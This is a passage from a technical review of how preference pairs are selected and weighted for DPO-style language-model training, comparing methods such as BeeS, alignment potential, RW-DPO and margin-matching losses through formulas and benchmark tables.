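The experiments nonetheless favour the rule over random selection. Qi and colleagues used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 on subsets of four datasets. GPT-4o judged the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers also trained reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the same subsets and tested them on RewardBench. All figures are percentages, and win rates are adjusted for answer length.

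| Dataset | Win rate, lowest 10% | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all pairs | Reward accuracy, lowest 10% | Reward accuracy, random 10% | Reward accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

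The win rate was about one point higher with pairs chosen by the two margins than with random pairs on each of the four datasets. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so this difference is no more than the sampling error of a single win rate, although all four differences have the same sign. Reward accuracy improved more, by 1.3 to 4 points. However, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was lower than with random pairs on three of the four datasets, including RLHFlow, where it was 69.9% compared with 75.6%.

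Qi and colleagues report that the method also works with other selector models and that keeping 10% to 15% of the data works best. Selection requires running two models on both responses of every pair, so it saves compute mainly when developers reuse the selected subset.

### BeeS: requiring support from both margins

BeeS treats the two margins as two pieces of evidence that the label is right. The implicit margins come from a pilot model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on 2,000 random pairs, and the external ones from the Skywork reward model. BeeS turns each margin $m_i$ into a probability by limiting it to a range from $L$ to $U$ and rescaling:

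$$p_i=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(m_i,L,U)-L}{U-L}$$

It then combines the probabilities as if the sources made independent errors:

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The formula extends to any number of margins by multiplying in more terms. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest $P$. In the experiments, $L$ is −2 for both margins, and $U$ is near the top of each distribution, for example at a value that fewer than 30 pairs exceed. The next table assumes that $U$ is 8 for both.

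| External margin | Implicit margin | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A margin of −2 or lower from either source therefore rules a pair out, unless the other margin has reached $U$, in which case the formula is undefined. Above −2, a very large margin can compensate for a weak one, so margins of 7 and 0 score the same as two margins of 4. A margin of zero should mean that the source scores both responses equally, but here it becomes a probability of 0.2, so these numbers are best read as ranking scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

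BeeS also leaves $\beta$ out of the implicit margin, which makes the lower limit stricter than it looks. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a log-ratio difference of −2 is an implicit margin of −0.2, so the pilot model prefers the chosen response with 45% probability. BeeS can therefore reject a pair even when the model only slightly prefers the other response.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. If the reward model and the pilot model both favour long answers, the formula counts the same bias twice.

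*Less is More* compares the selection rules on TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues), and UltraFeedback. For each rule, it trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama with DPO on 2,000 selected pairs. GPT-4 then judges the trained models' answers to 400 test prompts each for TL;DR and HH, and to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for UltraFeedback. "Near zero" means a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1.

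| Selected pairs | TL;DR win rate | HH win rate | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
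| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Each margin used alone did worse than random selection on one dataset. On TL;DR, choosing the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave a win rate almost 16 points below random selection, far more than the choice of test prompts could explain. On HH, choosing the pairs with the largest external margins gave a win rate only 2 points below random. That difference is within sampling error for 400 prompts, so the better-supported conclusion is that the reward model gave no detectable help on HH. *Less is More* suggests that HH contains preferences unfamiliar to the reward model.

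BeeS avoided both weak results and was far ahead on TL;DR. On HH, it was 2 points below selection by the largest implicit margins, again too small a difference to interpret. Each figure comes from a single training run, so none of these comparisons accounts for variation between runs.

The sign of the implicit margin matters as well as its size. In training, the loss on the pairs with the most negative margins fell about as fast as on the pairs with the largest positive margins, so the model learned the wrong preferences just as easily. A rule that keeps the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins would select both kinds.

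A larger experiment used 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset, to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The "Base" model had only supervised fine-tuning, while the "Instruct" model was Meta's released chat version. Llama-UltraFeedback combines the UltraFeedback prompts with responses from the Instruct model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Selected pairs | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
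|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest external margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

BeeS beats the better single margin by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Its practical advantage is that developers do not need to know in advance which margin will work better. The implicit margin was better on the original UltraFeedback, while the external margin was better on Llama-UltraFeedback.

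The selected pairs also helped models from other families. Compared with training on the full dataset, BeeS raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B from 18.0% to 26.0% and that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 39.7% to 46.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the gain was only 0.2 points.

*Less is More* also applies the method to iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses to 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. Training on the 5,000 best pairs per round raised the Instruct model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.5% to 48.5% and its unadjusted win rate from 53.1% to 55.0%. This saves training time, but five responses to every prompt still have to be generated and scored.

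Large margins can make training less stable when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.01$, 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS worked about as well as all of Llama-UltraFeedback. But at the same $\beta$, two passes over 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected by only one of the margins made two models sometimes produce repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral model, the log-probability of chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600, so the implicit margin grew much larger even though both responses became far less likely. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented this.

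### Alignment potential: the distance still to go

Huang and colleagues start from the result that the two margins are equal at the optimum. The distance between them, $|d-m|$, therefore measures how far the policy is from the optimum on a pair, so a larger distance means there is more to learn from that pair. They then change this measure twice.

The first change drops the absolute value. DPO and SimPO always push the implicit margin up, so they cannot correct a margin that is already too large. The signed gap $d-m$ gives pairs with such margins a low score, but it gives its highest scores to pairs with large external margins and strongly negative implicit margins, where mistaken labels harm training most.

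In the pair with margins of 6.2 and −5.5, the reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The prompt contains a passage about the Zulu, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the passage doesn't include the name. It doesn't, so "No answer" is correct. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 for the wrong answer and −3.4 for the correct one. The signed gap is $6.2-(-5.5)=11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this rule would select the mislabelled pair early.

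The second change takes the absolute value of each margin before subtracting:

$$M_{AP}=|d|-|m|$$

The mislabelled pair now scores $6.2-5.5=0.7$, below the average of about 1.3. The next table compares it with another pair from Huang and colleagues, about Tabasco sauce, and with two invented pairs.

| Pair | $d$ | $m$ | $\lvert d-m\rvert$ | $d-m$ | $\lvert d\rvert-\lvert m\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
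| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Tabasco sauce | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Policy undecided (invented) | 6.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Policy already past the target (invented) | 2 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

Alignment potential is almost the same for the Zulu and Tabasco pairs, although the policy contradicts one label and agrees with the other. The formula discards pairs on which the policy and the reward model confidently disagree, whichever of them is right. If the reward model had been correct about the Zulu soldiers, the score would still be 0.7, and training would miss a chance to correct a serious mistake in the policy. The formula also fails to filter out the reward model's errors when the policy is undecided, because such pairs score highly.

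A comparison with GPT-4 offers some support for the second change. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the top 10% under each rule, and GPT-4's judgements matched the reward model's labels more often on the pairs selected by alignment potential than on those selected by the signed gap. This held for responses from both Gemma and Llama.

Because DPO's implicit margin is zero before training, Huang and colleagues instead use the SimPO margin of the model about to be trained. To put the two margins on one scale, they divide each margin's absolute value by its standard deviation across the dataset, then multiply the implicit term by a tuned factor $\alpha$. A very small $\alpha$ ranks pairs by the external margin alone, and a very large one ranks them by how close the implicit margin is to zero. The experiments use values from 0.5 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. After this rescaling,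 the score no longer measures the distance to an optimum, so the evidence that it selects good pairs has to come from the experiments.

In the main selection experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it each trained with SimPO for one pass on the top 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs. The model being trained generated the responses, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled them. Compared with a random 40%, selection by alignment potential raised the two models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by large external margins or by small absolute implicit margins also beat random selection, but by less. The ranking of the selection methods stayed the same when PairRM supplied the labels for Llama and when DPO replaced SimPO for Gemma.

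Huang and colleagues also tested alignment potential on new data by adapting eva, a method in which a model rewrites existing prompts and a reward model labels its answers. Starting from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they added 10,000 pairs with rewritten prompts, chosen either by alignment potential or by external margin as in eva. Alignment potential gave a higher length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of model and loss, with gains of 2.9 and 2.6 points for Llama but only 0.6 and 0.1 for Gemma. In a larger test with Gemma, training on 30,000 selected pairs beat training on the full set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard.

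Their convergence theorem states that always training on the pair with the largest gap $|d-m|$ takes fewer than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof uses the variance $V$ of the difference between the implicit reward and the true reward. For a prompt with $K$ responses, a step on a random pair multiplies $V$ by $1-1/K$ on average. A step on the pair with the largest gap, which contains the responses with the highest and lowest differences, multiplies $V$ by at most $1-2/K$. With ten responses, reducing the error $\sqrt{V}$ to a tenth of its starting value takes about 44 steps on random pairs but at most 21 on the pairs with the largest gaps. In simulations with ten responses, random sampling took about six times as many steps as choosing the largest gap.

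The theorem does not cover alignment potential. It assumes that the reward is correct, labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, every response has its own adjustable parameter, and each step uses the ideal learning rate. Under these assumptions, a pair with margins of 6.2 and −5.5 is the best to train on, but alignment potential ranks it below average. The sampler also recalculates every gap after each step, whereas the experiments select the data once, before training. The theorem therefore supports training on the largest gaps when the reward is right. The absolute values in the final formula are a practical safeguard for when it is wrong.

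### Why the recommendations conflict

BeeS favours large implicit margins, while the other two methods favour small ones. Part of the conflict comes from using the same name for different measurements.

| | *Less is More* | Qi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred implicit margin | Large and positive | Lowest, including negative | Near zero |
| Policy that computes it | 3B pilot model | Separate 8B model | The model to be trained |
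| Preference training of that policy | DPO on 2,000 pairs | Iterative DPO | None by the selection method |
| Kind of implicit reward | DPO | DPO | SimPO |
| External margin | Preferably large | Not used | Preferably large |
| Share of pairs kept | 2% to 10% | 10% | 40% |

A large margin means something different in the first and last columns. If the model to be trained has a large SimPO margin on a pair, it already makes the chosen response much more likely per token, so further training on the pair may add little. A large margin from the pilot model means that 2,000 random pairs were enough to teach it this preference. The pair therefore probably fits the general pattern of the dataset, which is some evidence that its label is right. The target model may not have learned the preference yet, since its own DPO margin is still zero. It can therefore make sense to prefer large pilot-model margins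 to guard against bad labels, as BeeS does, and also to avoid pairs on which the target model has a large margin because they are redundant, as alignment potential does.

The best selection rule may also depend on the share of pairs kept. A developer who keeps 3% of a dataset can choose only pairs that both sources support and still have enough. Keeping 40% by the same rule would include many pairs with modest margins, so it might be more useful to avoid pairs that the model already ranks correctly. None of the three studies varies the share and the selection rule together, so this is a guess.

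These differences do not fully reconcile *Less is More* with Qi and colleagues. Both use DPO's implicit reward from a separate policy, and both test UltraFeedback. Yet in one study, training on the pairs with the most negative margins reduced the win rate from 82.9% to 37.0%, while in the other, training on the lowest tenth raised it slightly, from 17.5% to 18.4%. The benchmarks use different opponents, so only the direction is comparable. The harmful subset was more extreme than the lowest tenth, since its 2,000 pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback. A weaker selector does not seem to explain the difference, because a better selector's negative margins should be more likely to mark wrong labels, which would make the lowest tenth worse to train on.

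A direct test would group the pairs in one dataset by both margins, using the same selector throughout, and train the same target model on an equal number of pairs from each group. Running the test once with the target model's own margins and once with a separate selector's would show whether the source of the margin explains the conflict. Pairs with negative implicit margins should form their own group, because combining them with pairs whose margins are near zero would hide the most important difference.

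### Discounting labels that the policy contradicts

Instead of dropping pairs, a developer can keep all of them and trust some labels less. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and model the probability of its label as

$$w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

With $w=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With $w=0.5$, the probability is one half regardless of the policy, so the pair has no effect. With $w=0$, the pair counts as if its label were reversed. The method, RW-DPO, alternates between updating the policy and the weights. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label by more than a set amount.

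To make the threshold independent of scale, Luo and colleagues divide each implicit margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation. If the result $z$ is above $-c$, the pair keeps its full weight. Otherwise, their first update simplifies to

$$w=\frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-e^{-|z|}}$$

The language-model experiments use $c = 0.85$, which gives weights of 0.91, 0.66 and 0.60 when $z$ is −1, −2 and −3. Later updates can lower the weights further, but with these settings they stay above one half, so no label is reversed.

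Even a moderate discount can have a large effect on training. At an implicit margin of −0.5, a weight of 0.6 reduces the pair's gradient weight from 0.62 to 0.10. At −5.5, the same weight reduces it from 0.996 to 0.002, so RW-DPO almost removes the pairs whose labels the policy contradicts most, which are the pairs that DPO weights most heavily.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels. They compared RW-DPO with several methods, including PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the opposite label. They used the Skywork reward model to compare each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The last two columns show the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped pairs.

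| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO correction on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

Both methods protect the policy from random label noise, but finding the flipped labels does not seem necessary. PLC-DPO applies its correction to flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet its win rate is about the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. They may be correcting errors in the original dataset or limiting how hard the policy trains on difficult pairs.

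RW-DPO reduced the weight of 30% or 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correctly labelled ones. Because most labels are correct, at least half of the pairs with reduced weight were correctly labelled pairs that the policy ranked the other way. With 10% of labels flipped, about three quarters were. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy on the original preferences fell slightly for both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO.

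Even a perfect policy could not reliably identify wrong labels from one annotation per pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if normal and flipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is $1/(1+e^{|m^*|})$, where $m^*$ is the true reward gap. The error rate is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.4% for a gap of 5.5. A policy's confident disagreement with a label is strong evidence that the label is wrong only if that confidence is justified.

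That condition fails when the policy has learned a shortcut. Suppose it has learned to favour long answers, and a pair correctly labels a short answer as better. Because the policy disagrees with the label, the method discounts the pair, even though it could help correct the shortcut. RW-DPO's theoretical guarantees assume that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that label errors tied to a feature of the responses can break this assumption.

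In their simulations, when label errors depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle between the learned and true preference directions averaged 0.566 for RW-DPO, 0.591 for DPO and 0.153 for a model given the correct labels. Reweighting therefore removed only about 6% of the error that the wrong labels added. When errors were instead confined to pairs with a clear difference in quality, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the errors and only 0.8% of the correct labels.

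BeeS and alignment potential share this risk, because they too give low priority to pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the policy's implicit margins. Computing those margins with a separate model helps only if that model has not learned the same shortcut. It is safer to have people or an independent judge check a sample of the contested pairs before discarding them. If most of the labels are right, the rule leaves the policy's mistakes uncorrected, and the developer should keep those pairs at full weight.

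## Training losses that use the size of the score gap

A developer can put the size of the score gap into the loss, so that a clear win trains the policy towards a larger implicit margin than a narrow one. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this: subtracting the gap from the implicit margin as a target margin, turning the gap into a preference probability, using it to weight the pair, and penalising the distance between the gap and the implicit margin. Only the preference probability and the distance penalty aim to make the implicit margin equal to the score gap.

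### Where each loss stops pushing

Let $d$ be the external margin, $m$ the implicit margin, and $a > 0$ a factor that converts score points into the units of $m$. The push of a loss is its negative derivative with respect to $m$, so a positive push raises the implicit margin. For ordinary DPO, the push is the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, which never reaches zero.

**Target margin.** Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, added a margin to the DPO loss, a method known as ODPO. With a margin proportional to the score gap, the loss and its push are

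$$-\log\sigma(m-a\,d),\qquad \text{push}=\sigma(a\,d-m)$$

When $m$ reaches the target $ad$, the push is still 0.5, the same as DPO's push on a pair with an implicit margin of zero. The implicit margin therefore keeps growing past the target.

**Soft preference probability.** Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace the label's certainty with a probability $p=\sigma(a\,d)$ taken from the Bradley-Terry model:

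$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \text{push}=\sigma(a\,d)-\sigma(m)$$

The push is zero at $m=ad$ and negative above it, so this loss can reduce a margin that has grown too large. In the paper's example, a pair of poems with a score gap of 9 gets a target probability of 0.95, and a pair with a gap of 3 gets 0.7. The implicit margins should settle at about 2.9 and 0.85.

**Weight.** Multiplying the DPO loss by a weight $w$ gives a push of $w\,\sigma(-m)$. A positive weight changes how fast the margin grows but can't give it a stopping point when every judgement of the pair has the same label. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, uses a weight designed for labels that vary:

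$$w=\frac{\sigma(c\,d)}{\sigma(d)}$$

Here $d$ comes from a reward model trained on the same preference data. The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when the absolute gap is below a chosen threshold and below 1 when the gap exceeds it. If people choose the better response with probability $\sigma(d)$, multiplying by $w$ changes that frequency to $\sigma(c\,d)$, and the margin converges to $c\,d$. If the reward model contradicts the label by more than the threshold, Rho sets the weight to 1, because the formula would otherwise produce very large weights.

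NVIDIA introduced reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises it to any measure of distance between the margin $m$ and the target gap $ad$. The squared distance $\tfrac12(m-ad)^2$ gives a push of $ad-m$. NVIDIA originally used the KL divergence from the preference probability $\sigma(ad)$ to the policy's $\sigma(m)$. This KL loss differs from the margin-matching loss only by a term that does not depend on the policy, so the two have the same push. As the target gap goes to infinity, the KL loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

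### One pair through all four losses

The table uses the pair from the first worked example, which has an external margin of 2 and an implicit margin of 0.7. For simplicity, it sets $a=1$ and Rho's coefficient to $c=1.5$. The last column assumes many judgements that follow Bradley-Terry probabilities for a true gap of 2, and that the score gap changes sign whenever the label does.

| Loss | Push at $m=0.7$ | Push at $m=2$ | Push at $m=5$ | Stops at, one fixed label | Stops at, many judgements |
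|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 | Never | 2 |
| Target margin | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Never | 4 |
| Soft probability, or KL distance | 0.21 | 0 | −0.11 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight, $c=1.5$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.01 | Never | 3 |
| Squared distance | 1.30 | 0 | −3.00 | 2 | 2 |

With a single label, only the soft probability and the distance penalties give the margin a finite target. They also make the original label redundant, because the sign and size of $d$ determine the whole loss.

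Under the target-margin loss, the implicit margin stops at 4 because the preference enters the loss twice, through the labels and through the scores. At $\beta=0.1$, an implicit margin of 4 requires a log-ratio difference of 40. DPO with $\beta=0.05$ would reach the same difference from the labels alone. More generally, an accurate target margin has the same effect at the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $1+a$, and Rho's weight acts like dividing it by $c$. Either kind of method can therefore beat DPO at the same $\beta$ only because it lets the policy move further from the reference, so a fair comparison has to tune $\beta$ for DPO too.

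### Soft targets from GPT-4 and from Reddit votes

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on example dialogues, then trained them with DPO or with soft targets. The datasets were UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's scores, and a 55,000-item sample of SHP, a collection of answers to Reddit posts scored by upvotes minus downvotes. GPT-4 graded the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

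| Model and preference data | Before preference training | DPO | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are small, with only 0.13 separating DPO from soft targets. When Kim and colleagues removed only the tied pairs, 6% of that dataset, the DPO score of Gemma 7B fell from 7.40 to 6.93, which suggests that scores vary between training runs by more than 0.13. GPT-4 both supplied the training scores and graded the results, so the policy could score higher by learning GPT-4's biases.

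The SHP results are stronger evidence, because the gains are larger and the training scores came from people. DPO made Gemma 7B worse than it was before preference training, while soft targets improved it. Most of this benefit may come from treating preferences between closely scored responses as less certain. Ordinary DPO reached 7.08 when it trained only on pairs with a score difference above 5, about four fifths of the way from 6.49 to 7.23. On UltraFeedback, the same kind of filtering lowered the score. Subtracting a constant from every label's certainty didn't help there either, giving 7.12 compared with 7.53 for soft targets that depend on the gap.

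Kim and colleagues also found that, on UltraFeedback's validation pairs, the average implicit margin under DPO rose sharply in the third pass over the data while the MT-bench score fell. Under soft targets, the margin stayed moderate and the score rose. They then grouped pairs from older preference datasets by the probability that the 7B policy implied, and compared each group's average probability with the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly. The average discrepancy was 0.198 for DPO and 0.097 for soft targets. These discrepancies measure how well the implicit margin agrees with the labels, not how well it agrees with the size of the score gap.

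### A scorer that is right by definition

Sun and colleagues avoided the question of whether the scores are accurate by treating those of one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as correct. The model scored several responses to each of 120,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. The same reward model then compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting model. The win rates therefore measure how well each loss optimises for this model's scores, not whether people would prefer the results.

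| Loss | Llama 3 8B, familiar prompts | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 70B, familiar prompts | Llama 3 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Even with perfect scores, matching the score gap gave no clear advantage over DPO, which used only the order of the responses. The squared-distance loss did clearly worse. Its gradient with respect to the reward margin grows in proportion to the remaining distance, so a few pairs with very large gaps can dominate training, whereas the same gradient in the KL version never exceeds 1. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference.

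The KL version did better when the policy generated new responses during training and the true judge scored them. Its win rate on familiar prompts rose to 78.6% for the 8B model and 85.7% for the 70B model. The squared distance, which in this setting is equivalent to the reinforcement learning method RLOO, reached 77.9% and 78.5%. How the responses were collected mattered more here than whether the loss used the size of the gap.

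### Weighting pairs by the gap

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries with human labels. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a win counted only if the same summary won both times. Across five sampling temperatures, the weighted method's win rate against DPO was 31 to 35 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of pairs, the lead was 2 to 11 points. Rho tuned $\beta$ for every method, so a poorly chosen $\beta$ is less likely to explain these leads than if it had used a single fixed value.

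Two partial versions show where the gain came from. Against the original Qwen model, DPO had a net lead of 42 to 45 points. Changing the weights only for pairs with large gaps raised the lead to between 48 and 52, and changing them only for pairs with small gaps raised it to between 80 and 83. Rho concludes that learning more aggressively from subtle preferences matters most.

Another possible explanation is that the gain comes largely from down-weighting pairs whose labels contradict the reward model, which both the full method and the small-gap version do. Under the formula with $c=4$, a pair gets a weight of 1.34 if its label agrees with a reward-model gap of 1, but only 0.07 if its label contradicts that gap. The method therefore amplifies the agreeing pairs only a little, but almost discards many of the contradicted ones. Keeping the contradicted pairs at full weight would test this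 explanation.

The theory also promises more damping of large gaps than the method delivers. Rho's first proposition puts the optimal margin at $c\,d$ for every pair, but the proof covers only gaps below the threshold. Above it, reversed labels keep a weight of 1, and the optimum is

$$m=\log(1+e^{d})+\log\sigma(c\,d)$$

For $d=8$ and $c=0.5$ this gives 7.98, not 4. Even with $c=0$, the margin would fall less than 0.7 below the true gap.

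Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, instead give large gaps more weight. Their policies solve routing and packing problems, where a program can calculate the exact value of every solution, so a large gap is never a labelling error. Small gaps contain little information. Their final loss also includes each pair in the opposite direction with a weight of 1, which keeps the optimal margin finite. If the better direction has a weight of 3, the loss stops increasing the margin at $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

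### Guarantees when the ratings are wrong

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask how much a policy should rely on ratings that may be inaccurate. Their first method, RDPO, is the target-margin loss. They derive it by adding the rating to the reward that the policy maximises. The factor $a$ represents trust in the ratings.

Let $E_{\text{rating}}$ be the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap, and let $E_{\text{DPO}}$ be a bound on DPO's own statistical error, which shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs. If $a=E_{\text{DPO}}/E_{\text{rating}}$, then with high probability the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order

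$$\sqrt{C\,\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\,E_{\text{rating}}\}}$$

where $C$ is large if some policies favour responses that the dataset rarely contains. Accurate ratings therefore improve on DPO's guarantee, and bad ones leave it intact. This covers systematic errors as well as random ones, but only if the developer knows how large the errors are and sets $a$ accordingly. The guarantee also concerns an objective with the weaker penalty $\beta/(1+a)$, so it doesn't show that RDPO is better at DPO's original objective.

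The second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared distance to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(d-m)^2}{2V}$$

Here $V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings' errors. The known bounds for learning from labels alone grow exponentially with the largest possible reward $R$, because people almost never choose the worse response when the gap is large. Ratings reduce the relevant factor in the bound from $e^{R}R^2$ to $R^2+V$. For $R=5$, it falls from about 3,700 to little more than 25. The proof assumes that rating errors are normally distributed around zero and independent of the label. A judge that consistently favours long answers violates the first assumption. Binarised UltraFeedback violates the second, because its labels come from its ratings.

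Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six model-benchmark pairs and came second or third in the others. It used $a=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, and most of the other methods also used $\beta=0.1$, so part of RDPO's lead over DPO may come from its weaker effective penalty.

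ML-RDPO used $V=0.01$. For the pair with margins of 2 and 0.7, this gives the rating term a push of 130 and the label term a push of 0.33. As written, the loss is almost purely a squared distance, and the margin settles at 2.001. Yet ML-RDPO did better than Distilled DPO, which uses the squared distance alone. Viano and colleagues trained Distilled DPO with one-tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, so the difference may come more from training settings than from the label term.

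Swapping the ratings of the two responses in up to 30% of the pairs hardly changed RDPO's win rate with $a=1$. With $a=4$, the win rate fell quickly as the share of swapped ratings rose. Adding random noise to the ratings led to a similar conclusion. These tests support the advice to trust doubtful ratings less, but neither swapped ratings nor random noise resembles a bias that recurs across the dataset.

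### A noise scale for each prompt

A score gap of 2 can mean near-unanimity on one prompt and a divided audience on another. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt a scale $q$ for this reason. With a target margin $t$ based on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, they compare two placements of the scale:

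$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{q}-t\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m-t}{q}\right)$$

The version on the left divides only the implicit margin by $q$, so with $t=2$ and $q=2$ the argument of $\sigma$ reaches zero at $m=4$. The version on the right divides the whole difference, so with $t=2$ the argument reaches zero at $m=2$ for any $q$, and $q$ changes only how sharply the loss reacts around the target. Both are still target-margin losses, so with one-way labels neither stops pushing $m$ up.

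Most prompts have only one pair, which isn't enough to estimate the scale. A large difference between $m$ and $t$ might come from noisy preferences or from a badly fitted policy. Khorasani and colleagues therefore divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each leaving out a different group. They compute each group's implicit margins with the policy that wasn't trained on it, then fit a small network to predict $q$ from features of the prompt. The network keeps $q$ between 0.5 and 2, and its predictions stay fixed while the final policy trains.

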